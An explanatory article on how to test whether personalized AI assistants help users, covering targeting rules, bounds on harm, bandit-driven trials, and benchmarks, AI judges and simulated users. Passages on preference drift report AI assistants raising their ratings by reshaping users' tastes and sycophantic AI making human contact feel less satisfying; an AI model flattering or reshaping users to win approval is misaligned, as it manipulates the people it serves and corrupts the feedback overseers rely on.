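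A 2024 meta-analysis of 21 studies by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger found that students whose teaching matched their learning style did better by about 0.3 standard deviations. But matching helped students of at least two different styles on only 26 percent of the outcome measures. The rest did not show that different students needed different methods. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger judged many of the studies to be of low quality and the benefits too small and infrequent to justify widespread use.

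An AI tutor that asks students about their learning style and adapts its explanations needs to meet the same standard. If students who say they are visual learners do better with diagrams, the developer still has to find out whether other students do better without diagrams. People can have a stable preference for one kind of explanation and learn no more from it than from another.

### People who need help and people who gain from it

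Developers may want to target users who are doing badly. Records of people using the generic version are enough to predict who will be slow, so this doesn't require an experiment. Athey and colleagues call this approach predictive targeting. Causal targeting instead selects people by the estimated effect of the treatment.

In the reminder trial, reminding the students least likely to apply on their own, as predictive targeting would have done, worked very poorly. Reminding those most likely to apply worked better, and the best approach put students with intermediate chances first and those with low chances last. A reminder can be enough to get someone who is nearly ready to apply to do so, but it may do little for someone who has left college.

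A simple model shows why reminders may help most when a student's chance of applying is near the middle. Suppose a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by 1.3. A student with a 50 percent chance of applying gains 6.5 percentage points, while a student with a 5 percent chance gains only 1.4 and one with a 95 percent chance gains 1.1. Athey and colleagues used this idea to combine the two kinds of targeting. They predicted each student's chance of applying without reminders, which is relatively easy, and used the experiment to estimate how the effect depended on that chance. With their preferred rule, reminding half the students achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everybody. Targeting half with the causal forest alone achieved 68 percent, and reminding a random half would achieve 50 percent.

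The simpler model did better because it had much less to estimate from noisy data. It would do badly if effects depended mainly on something unrelated to students' chances of applying. Splitting students by a single fact, whether they were still enrolled shortly before the reminders, separated larger from smaller effects about as well as splitting them into two groups by the forest's predictions.

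None of these rules beat reminding everyone. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that reminders discouraged any students from applying, so targeting made sense only if messages cost money or made students pay less attention to later ones.

The people at greatest risk sometimes gain most, as with a drug that halves everybody's risk of a stroke. Whether need predicts benefit depends on why people are doing badly. Memory can help a user who is slow because she has to explain her job to the assistant every morning, but not one who is slow because her manager keeps changing the assignment. A developer can use the rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE) to compare a ranking by need with a ranking by estimated effect on the same new users.

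### Who gains from AI assistance

Two experiments with AI assistants, described in 2026 papers, examined who benefits, but neither tested personalization. They show how stronger and weaker findings can appear side by side.

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python or game theory in a single session. A random two-thirds could use a GPT model while studying, and everyone then took an exam without it. In both courses, students from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge appeared to gain more from access to the model. None of the four interactions between access and background was statistically significant, although the abstract states that these students tended to benefit more.

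Its other main finding is only a correlation. Among students with access to the model, those who tried problems themselves first, or checked and corrected its answers, got higher exam scores than those who copied answers. But students chose how to use the model, and careful students might have done better without it too. The researchers couldn't identify the similar students in the control group, because nobody in that group had the model. Comparing careful AI users with the whole control group therefore mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of being a careful student. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is observational. To test whether trying problems first helps, researchers could require a random half of AI users to do so.

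*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 recently hired customer service agents at Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access reduced the time needed to identify the problem by about 8 percent and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Because access was assigned at random, these results can be read as average effects of having the assistant.

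The paper also reports that the assistant helped the weakest agents most and harmed the best ones, and recommends considering agents' skill when introducing such tools. It divides agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The table compares the estimated effects on ratings with the simple change in ratings among agents who got the assistant.

| Agents by earlier rating | Rating before | Rating during | Change | Estimated effect of access |
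|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The similarity between the last two columns is a reason for suspicion. Customers rated only about 15 percent of chats, so luck helped decide which fifth an agent was in. Regression to the mean, the natural drift of extreme ratings back toward the average, would produce the same pattern even if the assistant had no effect on ratings. Comparing treated and control agents within each fifth would remove this drift. The adjustments listed for the table's model cover each agent's usual level and changes over time that all agents share, but not changes specific to each fifth. The estimates may therefore include much of the drift.

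One sign of harm is less affected by this problem. Among the top agents, access raised the share of customers who returned with the same issue by 0.9 percentage points, and the researchers had not sorted agents by that measure. Ni and colleagues cite what they call suggestive evidence that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines, since those who used it spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly. An employer who wants to withhold the assistant from top agents should first test that rule on new agents, comparing those with and without access who had similar ratings beforehand.

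### Why the share of users harmed has only upper and lower limits

A developer who gives everyone the personalized version will want to know how many users it leaves worse off. An ordinary trial of any size can't measure this, because it shows each user's outcome under only one of the two versions. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives the narrowest possible limits on that number for yes-or-no outcomes.

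Suppose 60 percent of users finish their report on time with the generic version and 70 percent with the personalized one. A user is harmed if she would be on time with the generic version but late with the personalized one, and helped if the reverse is true. Given these totals, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from zero to 30 percent. If nobody is harmed, 10 percent are helped. If everyone who is late with the personalized version would have been on time with the generic one, 30 percent are harmed and 40 percent are helped.

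In general, if p₀ and p₁ are the shares of users on time with the generic and personalized versions, the share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. Researchers can narrow this range by grouping users by recorded traits, calculating the limits for each group, and averaging them. In the table, half the users are beginners and half are experts.

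| Users | On time, generic | On time, personalized | Smallest share harmed | Largest share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 60% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Beginners | 30% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Experts | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone, using experience | 60% | 70% | 5% | 25% |

Splitting the results by users' experience shows that personalization harms at least 5 percent of them, although its average effect is positive. The obvious targeting rule is to give beginners the personalized version and experts the generic one, which raises the share of users who are on time to 75 percent. Even then, between 0 and 20 percent of users could be late with the version they get but on time with the other. The upper limit is 30 percent for beginners and 10 percent for experts. The best rule for these groups may therefore give many individuals the wrong version, and the trial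 can't identify them.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, publicly run counseling or privately run counseling. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Replacing private counseling with public counseling had a slightly positive average effect, and without information about the participants, the change might have harmed nobody. Once he took their traits into account, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the change must have left some people worse off.

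For outcomes such as minutes saved, the size of the losses matters as well as the number of people who lose. Kawakami and Tian split an average effect into total gains and total losses, each divided by the number of users. In the 60/40 example, gains of 3.0 minutes minus losses of 0.4 give the average saving of 2.6. They also derive limits for both parts. In the trial with users like Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, the limits allow average losses from 0 to 2 minutes per user. The average loss is 0 in case A, where everybody saves 2 minutes, and 2 minutes in case B, where Carla and Dan lose 4 minutes each.

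Repeated comparisons in the same people provide more information. In the earlier example of 100 users with eight pairs of days each, we could estimate that about 29 percent lose time on average, assuming that true effects follow a normal distribution. A developer who has only an ordinary two-group trial should report the range of possible harm instead of a single percentage.

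## Testing assistants that keep adapting during use

Ana tested her assistant with a fixed copy of its memory, but most personalized assistants keep changing what they store about a user. Each change affects the next answers, and the user's reactions to those answers lead to further changes. The assistant can wrongly conclude that the user has a certain preference, and its records will then seem to confirm it.

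### How early luck turns into a preference

Suppose an assistant is learning whether Ana prefers brief or detailed answers, and she gives a thumbs-up to half the answers of each kind. Thompson sampling, a common learning method, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the higher draw. If every success rate is equally plausible at the start, and Ana's first brief answer gets a thumbs-up and her first detailed one a thumbs-down, the next answer has a 5/6 chance of being brief. The assistant then collects little further evidence about detailed answers, so one unlucky rating can keep them rare for a long time.

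Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, simulated 5,000 experiments with 785 participants each, comparing two options that both succeeded half the time. By the end of 33 percent of the experiments, Thompson sampling had at least a 90 percent chance of giving the next participant one particular option. A standard test found a significant difference in 13 percent of the experiments, instead of the intended 5 percent.

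Real differences also became harder to detect. When the options succeeded 55 and 45 percent of the time, the test's power was about 80 percent with equal assignment but 56 percent with Thompson sampling, because few participants got the worse option. Adjusting the test for how the algorithm behaves when the options are equal brought false positives back to about 5 percent but reduced power to 17 percent.

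### Randomizing help at many moments

A micro-randomized trial collects that data by randomly giving or withholding help at many moments and measuring an outcome soon after each one. Such trials often randomize each person hundreds or thousands of times, according to *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019). An early example tested HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests walking or moving around. Over 42 days, the suggestions increased the number of steps people took in the 30 minutes after each one, according to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024).

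These trials estimate what statisticians call a causal excursion effect. If Aₜ is 1 when the app sends a suggestion at moment t and 0 when it doesn't, and Yₜ is the outcome soon afterwards, the effect is

E[Yₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 0)]

Both terms contain the same earlier suggestions, which the trial assigned at random, so the formula describes a single departure, or excursion, from the trial's routine, averaged over people. Researchers can also estimate it for particular contexts, such as weekday evenings. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) stresses that the effect depends on the trial's routine. For example, people who might act on one suggestion a day may ignore them all if they get ten. A developer can use the result to decide whether to send suggestions more or less often than the trial did, but not to predict what a completely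 different schedule would achieve.

Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, sent 54 people, mostly young adults at universities, a daily message about physical activity for up to four weeks. Each day, the system randomly chose one of five ways to produce the message. Two used fixed templates and three used a language model, which in one version could read the person's earlier messages and ratings. People found the language model's messages more helpful than the templates. The version with access to the person's history had the highest average rating, 3.89 out of 5, but did not differ significantly from the other two language-model versions. Even over a full four weeks, each person received each version on only about five or six days, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit of remembering the user.

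A short-term measure can also miss later effects. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026), 25 psychotherapy students practiced with simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities. Students rated the most useful one 5.9 out of 7 and the simplest 4.6, but a measure of how well they used questions fell in their next session. The drop may be due to chance, because the study ran 12 tests, three comparisons for each of four skills.

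### Whether HeartSteps learned anything about its users

In later HeartSteps trials, an algorithm learned when to send suggestions. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how it behaved with 91 people who had mildly high blood pressure. The app had five chances a day to send a suggestion. After a week of sending suggestions at random, it used a form of Thompson sampling to set each user's probability of getting one, always between 20 and 80 percent. The algorithm measured success by the number of steps the user took in the next 30 minutes.

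Every night, the algorithm updated its forecast of how much better it was to send a suggestion than not. For some users the forecast stayed positive for months, as if the algorithm had discovered that they always benefited. The researchers tested whether this could be luck:

1. They scored each user by the share of days on which the forecast favored sending a suggestion. A score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 counted as apparent personalization. Of the 63 users with enough usable data, 18 qualified.
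2. They created a simulated copy of each user for whom suggestions did nothing. To do this, they fitted the model R = g(S)·α + A f(S)·β + ε to the user's data. R is the (log-transformed) number of steps, S is the context, A is 1 if the app sent a suggestion, and ε is noise. They then set β, which determines the effect of a suggestion, to zero, and kept the noise and nearly all of the context as recorded.
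3. They reran the algorithm from the beginning on these copies 500 times. It made new random choices each time, so the forecasts differed.
4. They compared the real scores with the simulated ones.

They also tested three facts that the algorithm used for tailoring: whether the user's steps at that time of day had varied more than usual over the past week, whether the user was away from home and work, and how much the user had opened the app's screens the day before. For each fact, the score was the share of days on which the forecast was higher when the fact was true than when it was false. The simulated users still responded to suggestions, but the fact being tested did not affect their response.

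| Pattern in the forecasts | Real users | Simulations without the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always for or nearly always against sending | 18 of 63 | About 20% had a more extreme count |
| Nearly always for sending | 17 of 63 | None had as many |
| Nearly always against sending | 1 of 63 | All had more |
| Depends on step variation | 39 of 60 | None had as many |
| Depends on location | 7 of 12 | None had as many |
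| Depends on app engagement | 4 of 43 | Almost all had at least as many |

The total of 18 one-sided users is unremarkable, because the algorithm often produced that many in simulations where suggestions had no effect. But many of those simulated users had forecasts against sending suggestions, while 17 of the 18 real users had forecasts in favor. The combined total hid this difference. One possible reason for the negative forecasts is that the algorithm subtracts an allowance for the burden of frequent messages, which pushes forecasts below zero when there is no benefit to offset it. The researchers separated the two directions only as a refinement of the first result, but they reached the same conclusion with nine combinations of cutoffs.

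The study also compared each of the 18 users' real scores with the scores from that user's own 500 reruns. For 13 of the 18, the reruns almost never produced a score as extreme as the real one. Even if suggestions helped nobody, up to about three of the 63 users would land in the most extreme 5 percent of their own reruns, so a few of the 13 results may still be due to chance.

App engagement failed the test because the algorithm found just as many users whose responses seemed to depend on engagement when engagement had no effect. Engagement may still matter, because the definition used, based on the number of screens a user had opened, may have been poor. The researchers suggest reconsidering it. Step variation and location passed, but the location result is based on only 12 people.

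### What the reruns leave open

The method accounts for only one source of chance, the algorithm's own random choices. It treats the users and nearly everything that happened to them as fixed, so it doesn't show whether other users would respond similarly. It also relies on the simulated model, so the reruns could be a misleading comparison if the effect of suggestions faded over the three months or depended on context in a way the model can't represent. *Did we personalize?* lists these problems and calls the analysis exploratory.

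The results also don't show that people's health improved. Someone who takes a walk at noon because of a suggestion may skip the one she would have taken at two. Testing whether the algorithm made people more active overall would require a comparison group, such as one that got suggestions at random throughout.

Ghosh and colleagues define personalization as learning which action works better in a given situation and then choosing it more often. This is a weaker claim than fit, because the better action could be the same for every user. The algorithm learned to favor sending suggestions for 17 users, and for most of the 39 users whose forecasts depended on step variation, the dependence ran in the same direction. If people generally need the same thing, the developer could make it the default for everyone.

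A later trial supports this concern. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, applied the same kind of test to Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. Its algorithm learned one shared model from all participants. The reruns supported its conclusion that prompts help in the evening when someone has brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. In another situation with poor brushing, the algorithm's forecasts rose over the trial in a way that looked like learning, but they rose the same way in reruns where prompts had no effect. The researchers then simulated the trial with a separate model for each person, and the average brushing score was 69.4, slightly below the shared model's 69.7. With only 140 decisions per person, there was too little data for the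 separate models to do better than the shared one.

Sharing a model across users creates a different problem, because chance variation in one user's data affects how the algorithm treats everyone else. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) proves that many standard estimates can then differ between repetitions of a trial, however many people take part, and describes algorithms that avoid this. Better simulated users may help with the other weakness, the reliance on a simple model. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) builds simulated users from the activity records of about 1,500 people and refines them with HeartSteps data.

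### A proposal for assistants with memory

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write that no study has yet had a language model reason and choose from a fixed set of actions while learning from real users. The version with the history in Hofer and colleagues' study comes close, since it picked one of four motivational techniques each day. But no published study seems to have tested a general-purpose assistant's memory with reruns, so the following steps are a proposal:

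1. Keep some randomization. If the memory says that Ana prefers brief answers, the assistant still gives her a detailed one on 20 percent of requests where either would do.
2. Log the probability of every choice, along with the outcome, the model version and the contents of the memory. The log should include failures too. In the Oralytics trial, the service went down several times, and the app followed a backup rule that the researchers had written in advance.
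3. Hold out a frozen version. A random group of users gets an assistant whose memory stops updating on the first day, which shows whether continued learning helps.
4. Rerun the memory updater on shuffled feedback, to see how often it finds preferences in noise.

The table shows why the probabilities matter. Ana likes both styles equally, but her second hundred requests are harder, and by then the assistant has switched to mostly brief answers.

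| Requests | Probability of a brief answer | Brief answers rated good | Detailed answers rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100, easy | 0.2 | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Next 100, hard | 0.8 | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Total | – | 48 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

From the totals, Ana appears to strongly prefer detailed answers. To correct for the changing probabilities, the developer weights each answer by 1 divided by the probability that the assistant would choose its style. A brief answer counts 1/0.2 = 5 times in the first period and 1/0.8 = 1.25 times in the second. The weighted share of good ratings for brief answers is (16 × 5 + 32 × 1.25) / (20 × 5 + 80 × 1.25) = 120/200, or 60 percent. The same calculation for detailed answers also gives 60 percent. The developer couldn't make this correction without the logged probabilities.

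For the fourth step, the developer shuffles Ana's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the answers, then runs the updater starting with an empty memory. If 150 of 500 such runs produce the note "prefers brief answers" or its opposite, finding such a note in Ana's real memory is weak evidence of her preference. Shuffling only among similar requests from the same week keeps a series of hard tasks from distorting the test. Shuffling doesn't work for written comments, because "too long" makes no sense attached to a two-line answer.

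This tests only the updater, but in real use the memory also changes which answers Ana sees next. To test the whole cycle, the developer has to let the assistant choose again after every update and simulate ratings that don't depend on style. The result then depends on how accurate the simulation is. Simple shuffling also ignores that earlier ratings influenced which answers are in the log. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) describes how to weight the reshuffled data so that the test is exact, provided the developer knows how the assistant made its choices.

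### When the assistant changes what the user wants

All these methods assume that Ana has preferences for the assistant to discover. An assistant that gives her brief answers for two months may instead teach her to like them. Suppose she would rate the two styles as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Ana's preferences | Detailed answers | Brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 |
| After two months of mostly brief answers | 5 | 6 |

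With a frozen assistant that gives detailed answers, Ana keeps her original preferences and rates the answers 6. With a learning assistant, she gets brief answers, comes to prefer them, and also rates them 6. A trial that compares these ratings finds no difference between the assistants. But the learning assistant is a point worse when judged by her original preferences and a point better when judged by her new ones. Rerunning the algorithm doesn't resolve this, because her preference has really changed by the end. An assistant that learns from ratings can also raise them by making users easier to please, even if nobody designed it to.

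Some evidence suggests that AI use can shift preferences. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so these experiments alone can't show a lasting change. An assistant may also make the alternatives seem worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering AI does this over time. If a user then says she would rather talk to the assistant than to a friend, the reason may be that she now finds talking to friends less satisfying than she used to.

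To test whether an assistant changes its users' preferences, researchers can randomly assign people to a version that keeps learning or a frozen one for several months, then have everyone try both brief and detailed answers without knowing which assistant produced them. If the learning group prefers brief answers more than the frozen group does, the assistant caused the difference. Outcomes such as the time a report takes or the number of corrections don't depend on users' tastes, so they remain comparable even if preferences change. When the outcome is mainly a matter of taste, as with tone or companionship, researchers should report the result by both the original and the new preferences. Users may reasonably consider their new preferences an improvement, but ratings of the assistant can't settle that for them.

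## Checking benchmarks, AI judges and simulated users against real users

A trial with real users takes weeks, during which a developer may change the assistant several times. Researchers therefore often test personalization offline, without the people who will use the assistant. They give it prepared questions or have it talk with simulated users, which are language models told to act as particular people. Another model often grades the answers. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, surveyed 31 papers on personalization from a major 2025 language technology conference. All 31 relied on offline tests, and only two included a study with real end users.

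### What the scores measure

Common benchmarks score one or more of three things. The table shows what else must be true for a high score to mean that Ana benefits.

| What the benchmark scores | Example | What also has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts about the user | Asked directly, the assistant names Ana's manager | It uses the fact when that would help, without being asked |
| Adherence to a profile | The profile says "prefers brief answers" and the answer is brief | Ana really has this preference, and it applies to this request |
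| An AI judge's rating of tailoring | The judge gives the answer 4 out of 4 | Answers that look tailored to the judge help Ana |

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI assistants tailor their answers to users, using 1,500 user profiles. The demographic details came from real people, but a language model invented the preferences and past conversations. A simulated user receives a profile and one of 111 tasks, such as booking a restaurant, and talks with the assistant. An AI judge then reads the conversation, decides whether the assistant completed the task, and rates from 1 to 4 how well it tailored its answers.

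Most assistants scored about 2. When Claude 3 Sonnet also had summaries of the user's past conversations, its rating on simpler tasks rose from 2.13 to 2.59, while task completion rose only from 96.0 to 96.8 percent. The higher rating is evidence that the assistant used the information, but it doesn't show that anyone would be better off, because the bookings are imaginary.

Three people also rated 100 of the conversations. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.78 for task completion but 0.52 for tailoring. The raters followed the judge's instructions and rated on behalf of simulated users, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the instructions roughly as a person would, but not that its ratings reflect what a real user wants.

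AI judges are also less reliable when differences are small. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) used an AI judge to score how faithfully simulated conversations reproduced a real user's behavior. The judge's preference matched human labels 97.4 percent of the time when two conversations differed by at least three points, but 80.5 percent of the time when they differed by one point.

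### Better recall without higher satisfaction

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested whether better recall makes users more satisfied. Over four months, 40 people completed 1,872 sessions with Luke, an AI diary companion, under seven memory conditions, and rated their sessions from 1 to 7. Luke always had a summary of earlier conversations, and in one condition it had nothing else. In the other six, it also had access to the most important 10, 50 or 100 percent of the user's earlier messages, either all at once or through a search that retrieved ten of them.

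The researchers also tried the seven kinds of memory on three existing recall benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 19.7 percent with only a summary to 70.1 percent with the full history, but users' satisfaction with every kind of memory stayed within about 0.06 standard deviations of their satisfaction with the summary alone.

The researchers randomized sessions rather than users, and each person used each version about six times, so lasting differences between people could not distort the comparison. But one session could affect the next, since a user who has to repeat herself may keep doing so when she no longer needs to. Someone who used the full-history version for four months might also learn to rely on it and benefit more. Because every version included a summary, the study doesn't show whether some memory is better than none.

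The main analysis left out 11 people, nine of them because their ratings hardly varied, but including everyone gave the same result. The study had 84.5 percent power to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, but only 20.9 percent power to detect one of 0.10. The published standard errors give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to +0.13 for the effect of using the full history instead of the summary alone, so a large average gain is unlikely but a small one is possible. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80 percent power would take about 170 users, not the 70 that Sumida and colleagues estimate.

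Even a large benefit in the sessions where memory helps could be hard to detect in this average. Users explicitly referred to earlier conversations in only about 4 percent of sessions. If remembering raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation in each of those sessions, the overall average would rise by 0.02 standard deviations.

Sumida and colleagues therefore turned 72 of these moments into a benchmark. In one, a user says she will relax with the music Luke recommended. Luke wishes her calm and comfort but names no music, although the same model can list the artists when asked directly. With the full history, the model answered 78.8 percent of direct questions about such facts but mentioned only 7.9 percent of the facts in its replies. The 7.9 percent figure exaggerates the problem, because Luke's instructions called for one or two sentences, and a good short reply wouldn't include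 four facts. But only 22.2 percent of the replies showed any memory of the topic, about the same as when the model was given a summary. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, showed memory in about half of the moments, and again a longer history made little difference.

In the 48 rated sessions with such moments, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when Luke's reply showed memory. This is weak evidence that using memory well pleases users, because it is based on only 11 successful sessions and nobody randomized whether Luke remembered. A micro-randomized trial could test this by randomly having the assistant mention or leave out what it remembers.

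### Simulated users who are right only on average

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same experiment with real and simulated users. The 530 real participants, from 52 countries, talked with four models without knowing which was which: a generic model, one with the participant's details in its prompt, one fine-tuned on the participant's own earlier ratings, and one fine-tuned on everyone's. Participants slightly preferred the model fine-tuned on their own ratings to the one fine-tuned on everyone's. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, based on the person's demographic details and their own description of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations. In another, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

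After holding their own conversations with the four models, the simulated users collectively ranked them in the same order as people did, but they swapped the top two when they read real people's conversations instead. One of those two models was fine-tuned on individual ratings and the other on pooled ratings, so the error affected the comparison that shows whether fitting a model to one person adds anything.

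To see how well simulated users matched individuals, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D)/6

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random guessing. If Ana ranks the models A, B, C, D and her simulated counterpart ranks them B, A, D, C, they agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

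| Source of the ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Favorite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| One ranking for everybody | about 0.22 | 61% | 33% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The last row is the standard for comparison. Participants rated each of the four models from 0 to 100 and also ranked them, and their ratings did not always agree with their rankings. They gave both in the same sitting, so their ratings would probably agree even less with rankings they gave a month later.

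The row above it shows roughly how well a developer would do by predicting the average ranking for everyone, calculated from the published odds of people ranking each model first. Measured by tau, simulated users who read the real conversations did no better than this, and those who held their own conversations did worse. Reading the real conversations did help them identify the user's favorite model.

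Averages can be right even when many individual predictions are wrong, because the errors cancel out. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model in the list best 44.9 percent of the time and the last model best 7.2 percent of the time. Since the order was random, this bias helped every model equally and didn't change the overall ranking, but it made many individual rankings wrong.

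These errors matter most for personalization, which depends on knowing what each user wants. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer brief answers and 40 percent prefer detailed ones. A simulator that predicts that a random 60 percent of users prefer brief answers, and that the rest prefer detailed ones, gets the totals right, so a developer could rely on it to choose a default. But it is right about only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of individuals. A developer who used it to tailor answers would match fewer users' preferences than one who gave everyone brief answers, which would suit 60 percent.

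GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer methods of simulation are more sophisticated, but similar problems have appeared elsewhere. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than the people did, and AI agents succeeded more often with them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that even those people were playing assigned roles. Real customers can decide they no longer want the product, which a simulated customer with a fixed goal can't do.

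### What users of a research assistant noticed

Balepur and colleagues compared offline tests of MyScholarQA with users' reactions to it. MyScholarQA infers a profile from papers the user has chosen, suggests ways to tailor a report on scientific literature, and then writes the report. In the offline tests, an AI judge given a synthetic user's profile preferred personalized suggestions to generic ones 91 to 95 percent of the time. But five computer science students who tried an early version liked about 60 percent of both the personalized and the generic suggestions.

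The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used the assistant. They were satisfied with 73 percent of what they judged: statements in their profiles, suggestions, and the way reports carried out those suggestions. Their complaints about the rest included nine common problems that the offline tests had not measured. Some profiles treated a point from one paper as true of all the user's work. Some suggestions would have narrowed the report too much, and some passages were too vague to be informative.

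A developer could add these nine problems to the offline tests. To see whether that would work, the researchers gave four AI judges a definition of each problem, six examples and the information the users had seen, and asked them to predict whether the user was satisfied. The users had liked 67 percent of the test items, and no judge was significantly more accurate than always guessing "satisfied", though training on more feedback might help.

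The interviews recorded users' opinions of the output rather than any effect on their research, and they didn't compare personalized reports with generic ones. The 73 percent is therefore not evidence that personalization helped.

### When information about the user makes answers worse

Many benchmarks test a stateless model, which has no information about the user or earlier conversations. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste 13 questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions to stateless versions of the models. Answers varied more between accounts than between repeated runs of the stateless models. When asked to recommend companies, for example, the stateless models named Tesla 93 percent of the time, but the models in users' accounts named it only 35 percent of the time.

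Personalization may not explain the whole difference, because consumer apps also add their own instructions to the prompt. Varied recommendations aren't necessarily better or worse, but the accounts also gave a wider range of answers to two medical questions that each had a single correct answer. The researchers picked questions on which the stateless models already gave inconsistent answers, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

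Irrelevant personal information can cause errors. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that follows her profile and recommends fast tracks won't help her. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs requests with stored preferences, and the task is to decide whether the assistant should ignore the preference, take it into account, or let it determine the answer.

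When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86 percent of the time. Four models did so 6 to 38 percent of the time, even though the prompt included an instruction to consider whether the preference applied. GPT-4.1 was right in 28 percent of these cases, but in 96 percent of cases where the preference should determine the answer. A benchmark that rewards only adherence to the profile would not have revealed this weakness. The requests and preferences were synthetic, and researchers rather than users decided which choices were right. But Feng and colleagues found the same kinds of errors in 100 failed answers from a commercial assistant. Because they looked only at failures, they can't say how common such errors are in normal use.

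*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a framework called PRISK to test 13 models with a user profile, with memories of past conversations, with both and with neither. Adding a profile reduced accuracy by up to 4.3 percent on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, whose answers didn't depend on the user. It also made models leave out useful options when giving advice. With a profile, GPT-5.4 included 34.2 percent of the options considered useful for a user, down from 87.4 percent without one.

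An AI judge also scored how well models avoided irrelevant personal references, with 100 meaning there were none. When given a user profile, GPT-5.4 scored 86.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. Without a profile, nearly every model scored 100, as expected, since the models had no personal details to mention. Six annotators approved about 90 percent of the judge's decisions on this measure, but they saw its score and reasoning before deciding, which probably made them more likely to agree.

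PRISK is a stress test in which researchers deliberately wrote memories that relate to the question but don't help answer it, so its failure rates may be higher than those in ordinary use. The paper acknowledges that not everything it counts as a failure is harmful. A user in a hurry may prefer three suitable options to ten, and someone using a companion app may welcome a reference to her mood.

### What offline tests do well

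Unlike a trial with people, an offline test lets a researcher observe both potential outcomes, by giving the assistant the same request with and without Ana's profile. Comparing the answers shows how the profile changes them, but not how it affects Ana. Repeating the request also lets the researcher separate the profile's effect from random variation in the model's output.

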